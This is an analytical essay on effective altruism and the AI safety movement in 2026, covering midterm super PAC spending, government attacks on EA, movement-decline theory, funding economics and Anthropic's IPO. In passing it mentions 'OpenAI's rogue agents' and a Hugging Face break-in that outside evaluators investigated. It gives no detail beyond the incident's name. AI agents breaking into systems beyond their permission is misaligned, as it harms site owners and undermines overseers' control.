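The industry spent less on candidates than its opponents did, according to a tracker cited by Gage, which counted $27.9 million from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from the other side. Other counts differ, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) mentions a watchdog's complaint that Leading the Future broke disclosure rules by routing over $30 million through new Delaware companies. The $44.4 million is close to the $46 million that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team granted in 2024, so elections have become a major expense for people who want AI regulated. Little of it counts as effective altruism's own AI commitment, though, because Public First's money comes largely from an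 AI company and its staff, and the unions have no obvious tie to the movement. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. In the June primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim a win, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on AI. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is plausible, though a losing candidate might be expected to say so.

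After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

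A super PAC can inflate its win rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network whose spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56%. Leading the Future's victories in safe seats are equally uninformative about its influence.

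The perfect record of the groups that opposed industry-friendly candidates is also less impressive than it looks, because most of their targets were Republicans in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage names 13 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First backed in November. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, a Democrat backed by the industry beat a Republican backed by the safety network. Party therefore predicted these results far better than which side of the AI fight had paid for the advertisements.

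The super PACs may not have changed voters' minds, even though voters cared about AI. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But they think it's unclear how much AI affected the results, because more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

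Leading the Future's losses probably won't end the opposition. The group had just over $20 million left after the election and says it is already planning for 2028. Accelerationists who post online can lose interest, but AI investors will have a reason to fight regulation as long as it threatens their returns.

### What research finds about repression

Private opponents can outspend a movement, but only a government can prosecute its members or revoke its organizations' tax exemptions. The sociologist Jennifer Earl divides such repression into coercion, such as arrests, and "channeling", the use of tax rules and other laws to push a movement toward tamer activities. An American foundation is much more likely to face channeling than police violence.

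Researchers disagree about whether repression reduces protest. Christian Davenport, reviewing the field in 2007, found that protest consistently leads governments to use more repression, but that repression has no consistent effect on protest. Some studies find that repression reduces protest, some that it increases protest, and others that it has no effect or an effect that varies with its severity. One reason for the mixed results is that governments often crack down when they expect protest to grow. If protest does grow, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the crackdown caused the growth.

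Timing and public sympathy explain some of the disagreement. Karen Rasler found that repression during the Iranian revolution of 1977–79 reduced protest at first but increased it some weeks later. Karl-Dieter Opp and Wolfgang Roehl surveyed West German opponents of nuclear power and found that repression directly discouraged people from protesting. But it could increase protest among people who thought it was unjustified and had friends who encouraged them to protest.

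The effect of repression also depends on what the government targets. Christopher Sullivan used the archives of Guatemala's secret police to compare repression of open protest with repression of the organizing behind it, such as meetings and recruitment. Attacks on open protest tended to provoke more of it, while attacks on organizing reduced later resistance. Guatemala's police killed people, so the size of these effects can't be applied to the United States, but the distinction is still useful. An insulting post gives effective altruists something to rally against and leaves their organizations intact, but an order that stopped Coefficient Giving from making grants would cut off the salaries of people who do AI safety work.

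Ridicule can do some of the same damage as legal force. Myra Marx Ferree uses the term "soft repression" for ridicule, stigma and silencing, mainly by people outside the government. Applying the term to officials blurs the difference between ridiculing an organization and using legal force against it. An official who calls a charity dystopian may embarrass its staff, but the charity can keep operating.

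### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The US government's attacks on effective altruism in 2026 began with a contract dispute. In February, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Anthropic's leaders have never identified as effective altruists.

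In September, senior AI executives warned publicly about catastrophic risks, and the Trump administration responded with a social media campaign. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the campaign as casting effective altruists as the enemy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner.

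The slogan turned a technical argument about AI risk into one about loyalty to the country, the kind of values conflict that Meyer and Staggenborg expected to sustain a countermovement. Effective altruism is an easy target because about 70% of its members lean left, according to the 2024 survey that Forlini cites. Forlini also reports a worry that the attacks could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. Losing that agreement would hurt AI safety advocates more than the insults do, since they will need Republican votes in the Senate.

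The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a September poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and thinks opposition to AI had grown since the campaign began. But the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were also warning about AI at the time, so any change in opinion may have had little to do with the campaign.

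### Rhetoric without repression, so far

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had followed the September campaign of verbal attacks with an investigation, funding ban or legal action against effective altruism or its main organizations. This is limited evidence of restraint, because prosecutors and tax officials often start inquiries in private and less than three months had passed.

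The government did punish Anthropic. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court, but in October *Perilous surrender* (Kampmark, 2026) still described it as banned from supplying AI to the government because of its guardrails. The penalty could discourage other companies from setting similar limits. But the government imposed it on a supplier that had refused its terms, and people could still join, fund or work for effective altruist organizations.

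Before the September campaign, Republicans in Congress had already shown interest in anti-AI activists. In June, three House Republicans asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign efforts to slow American AI, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In July, six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups involved in AI policy. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), names the China-based businessman Neville Roy Singham and a network of socialist organizations, but doesn't mention effective altruism.

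Other nonprofits have faced subpoenas as well as letters. On the same day as the request to the Justice Department, the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed The People's Forum, a left-wing group in New York. Sundaram (2026), in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*, reports that the committee demanded information about its donors, grant recipients and foreign contacts. In May, the House Oversight Committee had subpoenaed the Sixteen Thirty Fund while investigating it over "dark money", according to a list kept by ICNL, a center for nonprofit law. A similar demand to Coefficient Giving would be expensive to answer and might make some donors and grantees nervous, even if investigators found nothing wrong.

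The risk of a congressional investigation will fall in January, when Democrats take over the committees and their subpoena power, but the executive branch will still control the Justice Department and the tax authorities. Forecasters worried about repression should therefore watch for a tax audit, a demand for grant records or a rule barring federal contractors from employing people funded by the movement, rather than for another hostile slogan, which would add little to the risk.

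### The label and the core

People with weak ties to effective altruism can easily avoid the stigma of the attacks by no longer using the name, while the most committed members may take the attacks as confirmation of how much their AI safety work matters. If so, AI safety work would lose its connection to the name but keep its money and much of its staff, and the remaining effective altruist community would become smaller and more intense.

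It will be hard to credit the September campaign with any such separation, because the separation had already begun. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said before the attacks that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage", though he defended the movement's underlying goal in the same interview. The article also illustrates how little the stigma has affected the use of AI safety work. OpenAI's president helped pay for Leading the Future, but the company called in Redwood Research, a lab funded by Coefficient Giving, after the Hugging Face break-in.

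Dropping the effective altruism name may also protect AI safety groups less than people hope, because opponents can still apply it to them. Hegseth used the term for a company whose leaders reject it. David Sacks's term "Doomer Industrial Complex" covers anyone with money or ideas from the movement, whatever they call themselves. Having other donors and allies would protect AI safety groups more than just dropping the name.

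The Centre for Effective Altruism's published growth figures stop at 2025, so they can't show how the community responded to the attacks, but figures from September 2026 onward could. If the attacks deterred newcomers but strengthened the core, fewer people would take introductory courses or attend their first conference, while existing members would donate more and renew their involvement more often. If the publicity helped, both groups would grow. Researchers would also need to ask AI safety staff each year whether they call themselves effective altruists, and track those who leave, to find out whether the field was separating from the effective altruism label.

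Giving What We Can's pledges would be especially useful if the organization published them by month and country. Pledges bunch around the new year, so each month should be compared with the same month a year earlier. Because the attacks came from the US government, American pledges should have changed more than pledges elsewhere. For example, if American pledges from September through December rose 50%, from 100 in 2025 to 150 in 2026, while pledges in other countries rose 20%, from 200 to 240, American pledges would be 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 times as high as the trend elsewhere would suggest.

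That looks like a 25% gain from the attacks, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is √(1/100 + 1/150 + 1/200 + 1/240), or about 0.16, which gives a 95% interval from a 9% loss to a 71% gain. Four months of pledges could reveal a surge like the Sierra Club's, but not a modest change in either direction. The comparison also would not separate the effect of the attacks from the effects of anything else that was different about the United States that autumn, including the midterm elections.

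## What happens when AI risk becomes a mainstream concern

A movement can lose support by winning people over. Supporters may decide that someone else is now dealing with the problem and stop giving time or money. Governments and companies may hire the movement's experts and take over its work, leaving volunteers with less to do. Or the public may move on to another issue before anyone solves the first. Most Americans now tell pollsters they worry about AI, so all of this could happen to AI safety.

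### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to a problem depends less on how bad the problem is than on a regular cycle of alarm and boredom. The cycle has five stages:

1. Pre-problem: conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery: dramatic events frighten the public, which is also confident of a quick solution.
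3. Realizing the cost: people see that a solution would take money and sacrifice, partly because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Declining interest: people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. Post-problem: attention stays low, with occasional revivals.

Downs set no time limits for the stages, so nobody can use the cycle to predict when attention will fade. More usefully, he claimed that institutions created in the second stage almost always outlast the public's interest. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed in 1972. Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, but Head Start, one of the office's programs for young children, is still running.

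The cycle mainly affects problems that hurt a minority, benefit a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting to watch. AI benefits many users and investors, but an AI catastrophe would hurt nearly everyone, and AI keeps producing dramatic news. This suggests that AI risk will hold attention longer than poverty or traffic did. However, nuclear war would also hurt nearly everyone, and Americans lost interest in it twice.

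### After the test ban treaty

In the 1950s, American and Soviet nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists found strontium-90 in milk. Groups such as SANE, founded in 1957, campaigned to stop the tests. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. The historian Paul Boyer found that 64% of Americans had named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964, and the issue soon disappeared from the surveys.

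The danger had not disappeared. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986. Boyer gave five reasons for the loss of interest:

- The treaty made people think the risk had fallen.
- Tests moved underground, where nobody could see them.
- The government promoted nuclear power, which made the atom seem less frightening.
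- Theories of deterrence made the arms race look stable, and too complicated for amateurs.
- The Vietnam War took up activists' time.

The dates support some of these reasons better than others. American combat units didn't arrive in Vietnam until 1965, so the war can't explain a drop that had happened by 1964, though it may explain why concern stayed low. The treaty's timing fits better, but two polls five years apart can't show that concern fell after it was signed. Some of the drop may have come from relief that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended peacefully.

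An AI law could have the same effect as the treaty if it dealt only with visible harms. Suppose Congress passed rules that stopped AI agents from breaking into websites but did nothing to slow the development of more dangerous systems. Alarming news stories would become rarer, and many people would reasonably assume that the government had the problem under control.

### After the nuclear freeze

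The second wave began in 1980, when the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in almost every state where it was on the ballot. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but it also voted that month to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October, and Reagan won 49 states in the 1984 election. The campaign shrank and merged with SANE in 1987.

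David Meyer, who found that antinuclear campaigns grow when officials are least willing to listen, attributes the decline to politicians' response. Democrats adopted a vaguer version of the freeze, Reagan softened his language and reopened talks with the Soviet Union, and moderate supporters felt that politicians had listened to them. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that public pressure pushed Reagan toward arms control. Both could be right. The treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles came in December 1987, after the campaign had been shrinking for about three years. Most supporters therefore left when politicians started talking about arms control, well before the two countries agreed to eliminate any missiles.

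Professional work on nuclear risk survived the loss of its mass movement for more than thirty years. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation started large programs on international security in the mid-1980s, just as the protests were shrinking, and funded researchers for decades. In 2021 MacArthur, by then the field's largest private funder, announced that it would leave because it no longer saw a likely route to its main goals, and the field lost much of its budget. AI safety also depends on a few funders, and is probably more exposed to a decision like MacArthur's than to the public losing interest.

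### How far concern about AI has spread

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. The statement made a view associated with effective altruists look respectable to people who had never heard of the movement.

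The general public now shares much of this concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13–15 September. In it, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate, a total of 63%. The pollster was Public First, a London firm that happens to share its name with the super PAC network.

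Established organizations from outside effective altruism have taken up the issue too. In November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, joined other nonprofits in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the plaintiffs want to block further work on the most advanced models and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger. They are asking for more than most effective altruists do, though the suit may well fail.

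Support for particular policies depends a lot on the options pollsters offer. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also offered the option of slowing development down, 47% chose it, and only 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

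Voters are also much more likely to worry about AI than to treat it as a top issue. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two. They made up about 93% of those who thought extinction likely (25 ÷ 27).

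The 6% figure predates the Hugging Face break-in, and AI probably ranks higher now. Still, 6% is far below the 64% who put nuclear war first in 1959, and below the 16% who still did after the test ban. The questions differ, but the gap is so large that AI risk clearly hasn't mobilized the public on the scale that nuclear weapons did. AI safety therefore has less public support to lose, and its advocates have less to draw on when they lobby Congress.

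### The same question since 2023

Tracking whether concern is rising takes several polls, and polls with different wording are hard to compare. The best available series comes from YouGov, which keeps asking Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more.

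| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Most of the ten-point fall visible at the end of 2024 had reversed within seven months, though anyone applying the issue-attention cycle at the time would have concluded from it that AI risk had reached the fourth stage. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The six-point rise is therefore only just larger than chance would explain, while the earlier ten-point fall is well outside the margin.

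Most of the rise since then has come from liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If worrying about AI becomes a mark of being liberal, it could become more common and still lead to fewer laws, because safety bills need Republican votes.

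Someone may answer "very concerned" to YouGov's question because they think extinction is likely or because it would be terrible, so Quinnipiac's question about daily life is easier to interpret. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good, up 11 points in a year. In September the figure was 53%. The break-in and the executives' warnings came between those two polls, so they don't seem to have changed how people expect AI to affect their own lives.

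There is no sign yet that people think the problem is being handled. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% disapprove of how Trump is handling AI and that few people think either party would do better. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, pollsters should ask the Annenberg question again. If far fewer people then answer "too little" without any real reduction in the danger, that would match the 1963 pattern.

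### What the next dollar is worth

Effective altruists have a reason of their own to leave a cause once it becomes popular, because their test for choosing causes favors neglected ones. A common simplification is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. If S is total yearly spending on AI safety and k stands for the size and solvability of the problem, then:

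- total good done = k × ln(S)
- good done by the next dollar = k ÷ S

Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, from $168 million to $1 billion. If the whole field grew at that rate and k stayed the same, the next dollar would do a sixth as much good as before. To offset this, k would have to rise sixfold, which could happen if, for example, effective altruists concluded that the chance of a catastrophe was twice as high as they had thought and that research could do three times as much to prevent it.

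A fall to a sixth doesn't mean that a donor should leave. Treat the $168 million as the whole field's spending in 2024, for simplicity, and suppose that the next dollar for AI safety then did ten times as much good as a dollar given to global health. After a sixfold rise it would still do 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, times as much. The two causes would be equal only when AI safety spending had grown tenfold, to $1.68 billion. In general, if a dollar does v units of good in the next best cause, spending on AI safety is worthwhile up to a total of k ÷ v. Effective altruists should supply whatever part of that total others don't:

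effective altruists' spending = k ÷ v − everyone else's spending

If companies and governments spent $500 million a year on equally useful work, effective altruists should add $1.18 billion. If they spent $1.68 billion, effective altruists should add nothing. But if k also doubled, the worthwhile total would be $3.36 billion, and effective altruists should still give half of it. Mainstream concern therefore leads effective altruists to withdraw only if outside funding grows faster than their estimate of the problem. Public worry alone doesn't affect the formula, because it adds no research funding.

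Logarithmic returns are only a convenient assumption. A very small field may get more out of each extra dollar as it grows, because new researchers need mentors, colleagues and computing power. A large field may do worse than the formula implies if it runs out of good projects.

### Why funders have sped up

Coefficient Giving has given more as the field has become less neglected, because it thinks transformative AI may come soon and expects new donors to follow. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking adds that money is worth more now than in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. Coefficient Giving recently approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve another grant, $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

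Shorter timelines can greatly increase yearly spending even if nobody comes to see AI as more or less important. Suppose a donor has $3 billion for AI safety and wants to spend it all before transformative AI arrives. The donor would spend $300 million a year if they expected that to take ten years, but $1 billion a year if they expected it to take three. If they plan for three years and AI takes ten, the money runs out after the third year, and organizations that grew to match it have to shrink. A boom driven by short timelines could end in a sharp fall in funding without any donor losing interest.

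The other reason is new opportunities. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, its spending is still well below the level at which the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, and falling neglectedness doesn't matter much yet. Its account should be treated with some caution, since Michels would have expected people who run an AI program to find good reasons to expand it.

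AI timelines probably don't fully explain the growth in Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, because its biosecurity grants grew about as fast, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. It also gave more to global health and farm animal welfare. Advances in AI may make biological attacks easier, which would link biosecurity to AI safety, but faster approvals and a larger overall budget probably explain some of the growth in both.

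### Withdrawal or growth

Effective altruists' spending on AI safety has clearly grown so far, but the total is a poor measure of whether neglectedness still matters to them. They could move money from areas that others have started to fund to areas that nobody else supports, as MacAskill has proposed for newer problems raised by AI. In the table's made-up example, other funders' yearly spending on safety tests rises from $50 million to $200 million, while their spending on theoretical research stays at $10 million.

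| Effective altruists' yearly grants | Safety tests | Theoretical research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| After, if neglectedness guides them | $40 million | $210 million | $250 million |
| After, if urgency alone guides them | $125 million | $125 million | $250 million |

The total is the same in both cases, so only a breakdown by area could distinguish them. Even a breakdown could mislead, because a breakthrough in testing might attract effective altruists and everyone else at the same time. Grant documents that explain why a funder stayed or left would help.

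If expected timelines became longer, it would be easier to test whether urgency explains Coefficient Giving's spending. If forecasters pushed back their expected date for transformative AI by five years and Coefficient Giving kept committing $1 billion a year, short timelines could not have been its main reason for spending so much. If it cut its grants while governments and companies were spending no more than before, the change in timelines would be the more likely cause. If it cut grants only where other funders had moved in, it would be following effective altruism's original rule of funding neglected work, and those funders would pay for the work to continue.

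## Absorption into the AI industry

Many of the new donors Coefficient Giving expects became rich by building AI, and many effective altruists work for AI companies. A movement that gets its money and careers from an industry may become reluctant to oppose it. This is a form of co-optation, which textbooks treat as a route to decline, though the study that made the term famous found more mixed effects.

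### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate cheap electricity and develop a very poor part of the United States. Local interests could have obstructed a powerful federal agency, so TVA promised to work through "grass roots" institutions. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency in the early 1940s. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or existence.

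Selznick used "formal co-optation" for cases where an organization gives outsiders visible positions but little power. This makes the organization look more legitimate, and the outsiders share the blame for its decisions. In informal co-optation, the organization gives real power to outsiders who could otherwise hurt it, usually without admitting this in public.

TVA's farm program was a case of informal co-optation. The agency handed much of it to state agricultural colleges closely allied with the Farm Bureau, which mainly served better-off farmers. TVA gained political protection, but it also took on its allies' causes. Its farm staff sided against a federal agency that helped poor farmers, and TVA largely gave up buying protective strips of land around its reservoirs. Absorbing outsiders changed TVA at least as much as it changed them. Gamson later used "co-optation" for groups that win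 recognition and nothing else, which covers only the formal kind.

Effective altruists have already held board seats at an AI company without gaining lasting power. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. Two later directors with ties to the movement, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal right, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned.

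An observer could look for three signs that separate co-optation from influence:

- Who sets priorities? Safety staff who can delay a profitable product have influence. If they can only give advice, the company may employ them partly for show.
- Can insiders dissent? It is a good sign if people criticize their employer in public and keep their jobs.
- Does outside criticism soften? It is a bad sign if groups go easier on a company after taking its staff's money or seeing their friends join it.

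Priorities matter most, because a company can afford to tolerate dissent that changes nothing.

### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why someone who worries a lot about AI might go to work for an AI company. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy and came to lead the team that studied how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The team tried to explain its reasoning clearly enough that readers who didn't trust its staff could check it. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave.

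Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite putting the chance that technology like the company's will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He argues that his work there could reduce the danger, because the character a company gives its models may affect what they do when they become very powerful. Against this, he considers whether Anthropic does more harm than good by adding to the race between companies, whether too many safety researchers are gathering in one place, and whether the job will limit what he can say in public.

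It's encouraging that a new employee could publish all this. Carlsmith showed the post to both organizations' communications staff first, but says he was speaking only for himself. The post is weaker evidence that staff can object to a particular product, since such an objection would harm the company more than general warnings do.

Whether such a move helps AI safety also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. Suppose a researcher would do 10 units of good a year at a company, and the next-best applicant would do 8. If the researcher's independent work was worth 5 units a year and nobody continues it, the move adds 2 units and loses 5. If the next-best applicant would have done only 3, the move adds 7, which outweighs the 5 lost. A movement that sends its best people to companies should therefore ask which of them would be hard to replace in their work outside those companies.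 Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, also joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so the personal ties between the movement's main funder and the company are unusually close.

### Who sets Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic's founders expected commercial pressure and tried to limit it. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that corporate law's main ways of holding directors accountable push them to put stockholders' financial interests first. The company therefore gave a separate trust the right to elect some of its directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trust now elects four of the seven directors. The other three are elected by a general shareholder vote, in which the founders hold 50.1%. The trustees choose their own successors. Zachary Robinson, who now heads CEA, was one of the original five trustees.

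People with ties to effective altruism have therefore had a say in who runs Anthropic, but they have less freedom to choose safety over growth than the voting rules suggest. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all of them for computing power, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic would still owe this money if its board paused development because of a safety problem. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in November 2026, which would cover that year's payments but only a small part of the rest.

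The Tennessee Valley Authority gave up its land policy to keep its allies. Anthropic's directors could face a similar choice. Nobody will know how much power the trustees have until they back a decision that costs the company a lot of revenue.

### Dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) dates the first news report to 1 October and the researchers' open letter to 8 October. In the letter, they denied mishandling sensitive information and said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

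In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

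Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the researchers shared. A company has good reasons to protect secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But the dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is correct. Staff who don't know exactly what the rules forbid will probably tell outside evaluators less than the rules allow.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before his equity vested, and warned in a widely read post that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had worried about AI long before he joined the industry and that effective altruists helped him publicize his exit. Goertzel means this as a criticism, but if he is right, Coxon worked for two AI companies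 without either changing his mind. That counts against the idea that a job in the industry soon turns critics into supporters. However, Coxon had to give up his equity to leave when he did, and colleagues with more to lose may have kept similar views to themselves.

### How much money could reach AI safety

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the company had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. Canelakes describes three large sources of charitable money, all of which rise and fall with the share price.

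| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | When large gifts could start | Who chooses the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company | $74 billion | No timetable | The company |
| Shares pledged by staff, plus the company's match | About $70 billion | Spring 2027 for most staff | Mainly the staff |
| The seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares | About $118 billion | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | The founders |

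The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain. Anthropic's filing with regulators describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. They could keep their promises without losing control of the company. Sataua notes that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast the founders' controlling vote.

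The Public Benefit Fund will probably do little for AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving, such as helping workers affected by AI. The company also says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

About half of the staff take part in the donation program. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Giving was part of the culture early on. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), a hostile essay, retells a former employee's story of being asked in a job interview whether he would give two-thirds of his equity to charity. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer.

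Published estimates of the staff's giving cover all causes, so the share for AI safety is a guess. Similar donors' current giving is one guide. Moore (2026), who works at Giving What We Can, estimates how effective-giving organizations split the money they moved in 2025 among causes. About half of Coefficient Giving's money went to reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Among organizations other than Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the share was about 20%.

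If Anthropic's staff gave 10% to 50% of their $70 billion to reducing catastrophic risks, that would be $7 billion to $35 billion, or $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. For comparison, Coefficient Giving expects to commit a little over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Staff might give more than half to AI safety because they work on AI all day, or they might feel that their jobs already cover AI and donate to malaria charities instead.

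The money may also arrive slowly. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for paying out. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who says that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe", though he expects donors from the AI industry to feel more urgency. An AI safety group that hires in early 2027 counting on these pledges could run out of money before the first donations arrive.

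### A donor base that depends on one industry

When FTX collapsed, AI safety had another large donor whose wealth came mostly from a different industry. Now its donors' wealth is increasingly tied to AI. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. This addresses one conflict of interest, but the nonprofit still has more to give when Anthropic does well.

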